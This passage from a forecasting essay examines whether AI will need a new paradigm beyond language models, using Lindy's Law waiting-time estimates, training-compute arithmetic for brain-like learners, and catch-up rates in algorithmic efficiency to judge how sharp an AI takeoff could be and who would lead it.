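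Byrnes doesn't think adding reasoning was that large a change, as he still attributes most of the models' ability to imitation. The example also favors the gradualists more than a real change of paradigm would. OpenAI added reasoning to a model that already had a vast amount of knowledge and could write fluently. In the toy model's terms, it improved one part when several others were already at a high level, so even a crude version gave better answers. Companies could also run the new models on the same chips and sell them to the same customers.

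A method that replaced language models might have to learn language, build up knowledge and find users from scratch, while competing with reasoning models. That could delay its first useful version by years. Most of its progress could also fail to show up in Epoch's index, which depends on tests that a system has to be able to read. Even a machine that learned as well as a bright two-year-old, which would be a major achievement, would score close to zero.

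## What computing power and language models add when the new method arrives

A new method may have to learn everything from scratch, but the data centres, AI companies and language models will already exist when it arrives. Scott Alexander thinks this makes the question of whether AI needs a new paradigm matter much less than sceptics suppose. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he argues that a new paradigm will most likely start wherever language models stop working, and then improve at the same rate.

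He says companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody finds a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

Alexander expects companies to leave riskier ideas alone as long as more computing power keeps improving language models. If the improvement ever stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, and then scaling to resume. So he would forecast AI by extrapolating from language models even if the final advances come from a different method.

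His companion essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a precedent. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and was replaced by a better one. Anyone who extrapolated the trend through those changes would have predicted the record well for a long time. But the record then stuck at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to develop anything faster. AI companies have plenty of reason to look for a successor to current methods, though that doesn't guarantee they will find one within months.

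Alexander's claim about the starting point is stronger than his claim about the rate. A laboratory won't switch to a method that does worse than what it already sells, so the changeover should, almost by definition, happen when the new method performs about as well as language models. No similar constraint determines how fast progress will be afterwards. The pace of improvement on Epoch's index nearly doubled in 2024, the year OpenAI taught its models to reason at length.

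His two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If large laboratories ignore new methods while language models improve, small groups will keep refining those methods on a few chips. A large laboratory that then adopted one could give it thousands of times more computing power within weeks, and the method might not stay near the level of language models for long.

### What the waiting-time rule assumes

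For an advance as large as the nine-year-old transformer, Alexander's use of Lindy's Law puts the chance of waiting longer than t years at

P(wait > t) = 9 / (9 + t).

As he says, the formula gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of an advance within three. But it also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

He also describes the rule as saying that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it has already. This is a different claim, because the formula above has an infinite average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, does define the law by the average. If the average remaining wait always equals the present age, the chance of waiting longer than t becomes

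[9 / (9 + t)]^2.

The average is now nine years, but the median is 3.7 and the 25th percentile is 1.4. Two interpretations of the same rule of thumb therefore give medians that differ by more than a factor of two.

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) criticized the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's use of the first formula as a universal rule. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that because nothing was special about the timing of his visit, the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

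Caves replied with the example of a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Under Gott's formula, she has a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Knowing that something has lasted 50 years rules out every shorter lifetime, but the rest of the forecast has to come from prior knowledge of how long such things last.

Under the formula, an AI breakthrough becomes less likely the longer people have waited for it. The chance of a new paradigm is 10% in the next year, but if none has come by 2035, the chance for the following year is about 5%. This decline would make sense if a long wait showed that the problem was hard, but the number of people working on it is also growing very fast. Alexander accepts this and expects progress to be faster than the formula predicts, which he calls a useful upper bound.

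The choice of starting date makes a bigger difference. Alexander draws a family tree of AI methods and asks how far back AGI and language models will turn out to share an ancestor. Reasoning models date from 2024, so by the rule another advance of that size should come in about two years. Multi-layer neural networks date from 1967, so an advance on that scale should take 59 years, with a 25% chance of it coming within 20. LeCun expects the new method to stay within deep learning, while Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, which is hard to place on the tree.

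Even with the nine-year clock, the formula gives a 36% chance of a wait under five years, 38% of five to 25 years, and 26% of a longer one. Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years", which gives the middle range more weight than the formula does, so he is claiming to have information that the formula doesn't use. He bases his doubts about the next five years on his own view of the research, which is the sort of information Caves says a forecaster should use.

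A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* offered another reason to think the wait could be short. Training a system with about as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and should cost around $30,000 five years later. If AGI needs something like that amount, researchers can now afford many attempts. The reader put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20%, even if progress in language models stalled. Another reader asked why one lifetime should be the right amount, when evolution had far more data to work with. Nobody can answer that until somebody builds AGI, but the falling price lets small groups run experiments they couldn't have paid for ten years ago.

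### Ten chips or 200,000

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will take 1,000 times less computation to train than language models did in 2022. He has GPT-4 in mind, and cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for it, so his figure for the new method is 2 × 10^22. In training, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, far below the best figure on its specification sheet. The time a training run needs is then

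seconds = 2 × 10^22 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

Greenblatt's estimate for the human brain over a lifetime, 3 × 10^23 operations, is 15 times higher and gives a second set of times.

| H100 chips | Byrnes's guess | A human lifetime of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 days | 2.4 years |
| 2,000 | 7 hours | 4 days |
| 200,000 | 4 minutes | About an hour |

Byrnes expects a run to take a couple of weeks on "ten H100s or whatever". By this arithmetic it would take about 40 chips, but that hardly affects his argument, because that many are still cheap and easy to hide.

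In practice, training an AI would take longer than four minutes. If each step of learning depends on the one before, adding chips stops helping at some point, and a system that learns by acting has to wait to see what its actions do. The spare capacity is more useful for running many experiments at once. In one day, 200,000 chips could do the computation for about 350 runs of the size Byrnes imagines, while the team with ten chips could finish about six in a year.

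In the same 58 days, a large laboratory could also train a much less efficient version of the method, one that needs 20,000 times as much computation as the small team can use. The same chips could then run the AI after training. Byrnes expects that the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed.

All this assumes that the new method needs little computation and runs well on chips that companies bought for language models. If LeCun is right that matching a brain takes between 100,000 and a million GPUs, the largest data centres would have little or no computing power left after matching one. Another of Byrnes's readers thinks GPUs are badly suited to the job because they are better at arithmetic than at passing signals between huge numbers of connected cells, which is the brain's strength. This reader suggested that matching one brain would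 take 5,000 GPUs, but the number came from a conversation with an OpenAI model and the reader hadn't checked it, so it deserves very little weight. The general worry is still sensible, and developers might need months to write software that uses the old chips well.

### How long a large laboratory would stay ahead

A small team can overcome a 20,000-fold disadvantage by making the method more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, and the small team has the benefit of every improvement, it can match the large laboratory's first system after

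log(20,000) / log(g) years.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the algorithms behind language models have improved. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks both figures are misleading. He thinks the core learning algorithm has become less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% better each year, leaving aside the transformer itself and better training data.

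MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets much higher numbers because it measures how fast developers can match an ability others have already reached. It finds about 60-fold progress a year by one method and 16-fold by another. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

| Efficiency gain each year | Where the rate comes from | Time to make up 20,000-fold |
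|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes on the core algorithm since 2018 | 38 years |
| 3-fold | Usual estimate for language models | 9 years |
| 6-fold | Twice the usual estimate | 5.5 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast for catching up | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest estimate | 2.4 years |
| 140-fold | What closing the gap in two years requires | 2 years |

The catch-up rate suits this question because the small team would be trying to match something a large laboratory had already done. A reader of the same post objected that the high estimates come mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expected that leaving them out would give a result close to the older estimates. This is a good objection to using the 60-fold figure for language models in general, but it has less force here,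 because the first version of a new method to run on a huge cluster could easily also rely on computing power to make up for a poor design. The reader also accepted that the models that follow an inefficient one reach its level with far less computing power.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses one of those models, China's DeepSeek-V3, as an example. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. That is an 11-fold reduction, but the DeepSeek run would still have taken 32 years on ten chips. Because the company still needed a large cluster to catch up, its success is poor evidence about what someone with only a few chips could do.

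The innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, as Epoch also points out. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the same point about the past decade as a whole. It draws on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the big savings grew with computing power, so a team that stayed on ten chips would have missed most of them. If the new method behaves like language models, the small team's rate of improvement could be nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

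Byrnes expects the first working version of the new method to be fairly efficient already. Like some others, he thinks people working on a machine learning method soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. He estimates that an early, slapdash implementation of a language model might run at a twentieth of the speed it could reach. On this view, nobody would ever have a working version that needed 20,000 times too much computing power. He thinks the history of language models supports him, though he doesn't consider this kind of comparison very strong evidence. The methods in that history also ran on companies' large clusters from early on. And a twentyfold gain from tidying up the code would still leave 1,000-fold of the 20,000-fold gap, which would take another six years to close at the usual rate.

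The arithmetic supports Greenblatt's expectation that a large cluster will be automating much of AI research before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Even if efficiency improved 140-fold a year, a laboratory that used its whole advantage in computing power would be two years ahead. Byrnes's forecast requires either that the method never goes through a stage where it works but wastes computing power, or that the large laboratories aren't paying attention during that stage. The second is easier to imagine if, as Alexander believes, they won't pursue new paradigms while language models keep improving.

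Some groups fall between these extremes. Sutskever's SSI and LeCun's AMI Labs have raised far more than ten chips cost. A start-up with 2,000 chips would be only 100-fold behind a laboratory with 200,000, a gap that closes in about four years at the usual rate, or a year and a half at 20-fold a year. If several start-ups of that size are working on the method, it is unlikely to be known to only one small team, though the public may still be unfamiliar with it.

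Even on a large cluster, the sharpness of the takeoff depends on how much computing power is still spare when the AI reaches the level of a skilled person, because that spare power can only be used once. If a laboratory needs all 200,000 of its chips to reach that level, further gains have to wait for better algorithms or new data centres. If a small team gets there on ten chips, any laboratory with 200,000 chips that learns the method can give it 20,000 times as much computation, which is 4.3 tenfold increases. At Greenblatt's general guess of 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, the AI would gain 5.2, close to the 5.5 he put between a skilled Go player and a strongly superhuman one. At 2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, it would gain 8.6.

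These returns might not hold over such a large range, and somebody would still have to make the method work on a big cluster. Even so, by this estimate, chips that companies have already bought could take an AI through the range of human ability without recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects a system efficient enough to run in a basement without data centres, but existing data centres would make such a system more dangerous. The best chance of a gradual takeoff is for large laboratories to try the method early, while it is still expensive.

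### If language models absorb the new ingredient

Greenblatt suggests that developers would combine an early version of the new method with language models. Even if the brain's algorithm doesn't learn by imitation, this requires only that developers can somehow use human data, and he thinks they can. He disputes that language models are mimics, pointing out that training them on miscellaneous computer code makes them better at all kinds of other things.

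Byrnes doubts that language models can usefully be combined with parts of the brain's design. He says AI researchers already know about many of the brain's useful parts, such as feedback loops and ways of learning from changes in one's own predictions, and use them wherever they help. They lack the learning algorithm of the cortex, and he doesn't think anyone can add that to a language model.

He may be right, but he can't know this about an algorithm that he says nobody has discovered. A new learner could also benefit from a language model without containing one. It could ask the model questions, as people do, and have it provide exercises or simulated environments to practise in. AlphaZero had to learn Go by playing against itself, but a machine with the learning ability of a bright child would have a tutor with very broad knowledge from the start. The combination could be useful before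 the learner could do much by itself, and the tutoring could also help the learner reach expert level sooner.

Which of these effects is larger depends on what current models lack. Continual learning would be fairly easy to sell as an improvement to an existing model. Even a first version that worked badly would remember some of what customers told it, and everyone could watch the feature get better. LeCun's world models would be harder to add to an existing model, because he wants the reasoning to happen in an abstract representation rather than in text.

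If language models absorb the new method, the last step could also be bigger. A language model already has broad knowledge, fluent writing, the ability to use software and hundreds of millions of users. If only one weakness stops it from doing most jobs, fixing that weakness would change a great deal at once, much as the last part did in the toy model where ability depends on the weakest part. People would probably see the change coming, because companies would be selling earlier attempts, but they might not have years to adjust.

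Greenblatt estimated about a 10% chance that an abrupt algorithmic jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress would happen before AI can fully automate AI research. He put the chance of such a jump at any time before extreme superintelligence at about 20%. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate the possibility.

### If language models discover it

Language models might also find the new paradigm themselves, but Byrnes expects them to remain ordinary research tools. In 2025 he reported a poll of his followers on X. Most thought language models had helped programmers more than code editors had, though a substantial minority disagreed.

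Language models have improved a lot since then. When Byrnes spoke to Liron Shapira in February 2026, Shapira said he hardly looked at his own code any more and an AI agent could finish in half an hour work that once took him a weekend. Byrnes believed such reports but hadn't got around to installing a coding agent. He still expects the models to struggle most with unfamiliar tasks, and discovering a new learning algorithm is an extremely unfamiliar task.

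The companies' own measurements suggest that the models are becoming more than search engines. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

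An outside test found a similar division of labour. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a similar result. Two cases are very few, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. But the agents failed at deciding what was worth trying and what the results meant, the part of research that a search for a new paradigm would depend on most.

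Anthropic's September 2026 system card doesn't report a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Epoch's index has gone on rising at about 14 points a year. This is less of a disappointment for believers in automated research than it may seem. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Agents would have to take over half of the work before the pace doubled, and more than that if they need time or supervision. A speed-up of 1.35 would shorten a nine-year wait for a new paradigm to less than seven. It would matter even if the models never had an original idea, provided researchers used them to test their own ideas faster.

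Byrnes replies that he isn't sure he cares whether language models make the discovery, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. His position is consistent, but better tools would also affect what happens afterwards. If agents took negligible time to do half of the 30 person-years of work he estimates, a team that would have needed two years would need one. The ordinary assistants he expects would therefore speed up the takeoff he predicts.

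Research agents would also change where the new paradigm is likely to begin, because they are most useful to whoever can afford to run the most of them and give them chips for their experiments. The missing idea may already have been published. In small experiments, the transformer looked like just another decent improvement, and a neglected method could look equally unremarkable on ten chips but work very well on 200,000. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as moderate evidence that trying to limit algorithmic progress without limiting computing power won't work. A company could set thousands of agents to retesting old ideas on a large cluster. If somebody finds the next paradigm that way, they will do it inside one of the few organisations with the most computing power.
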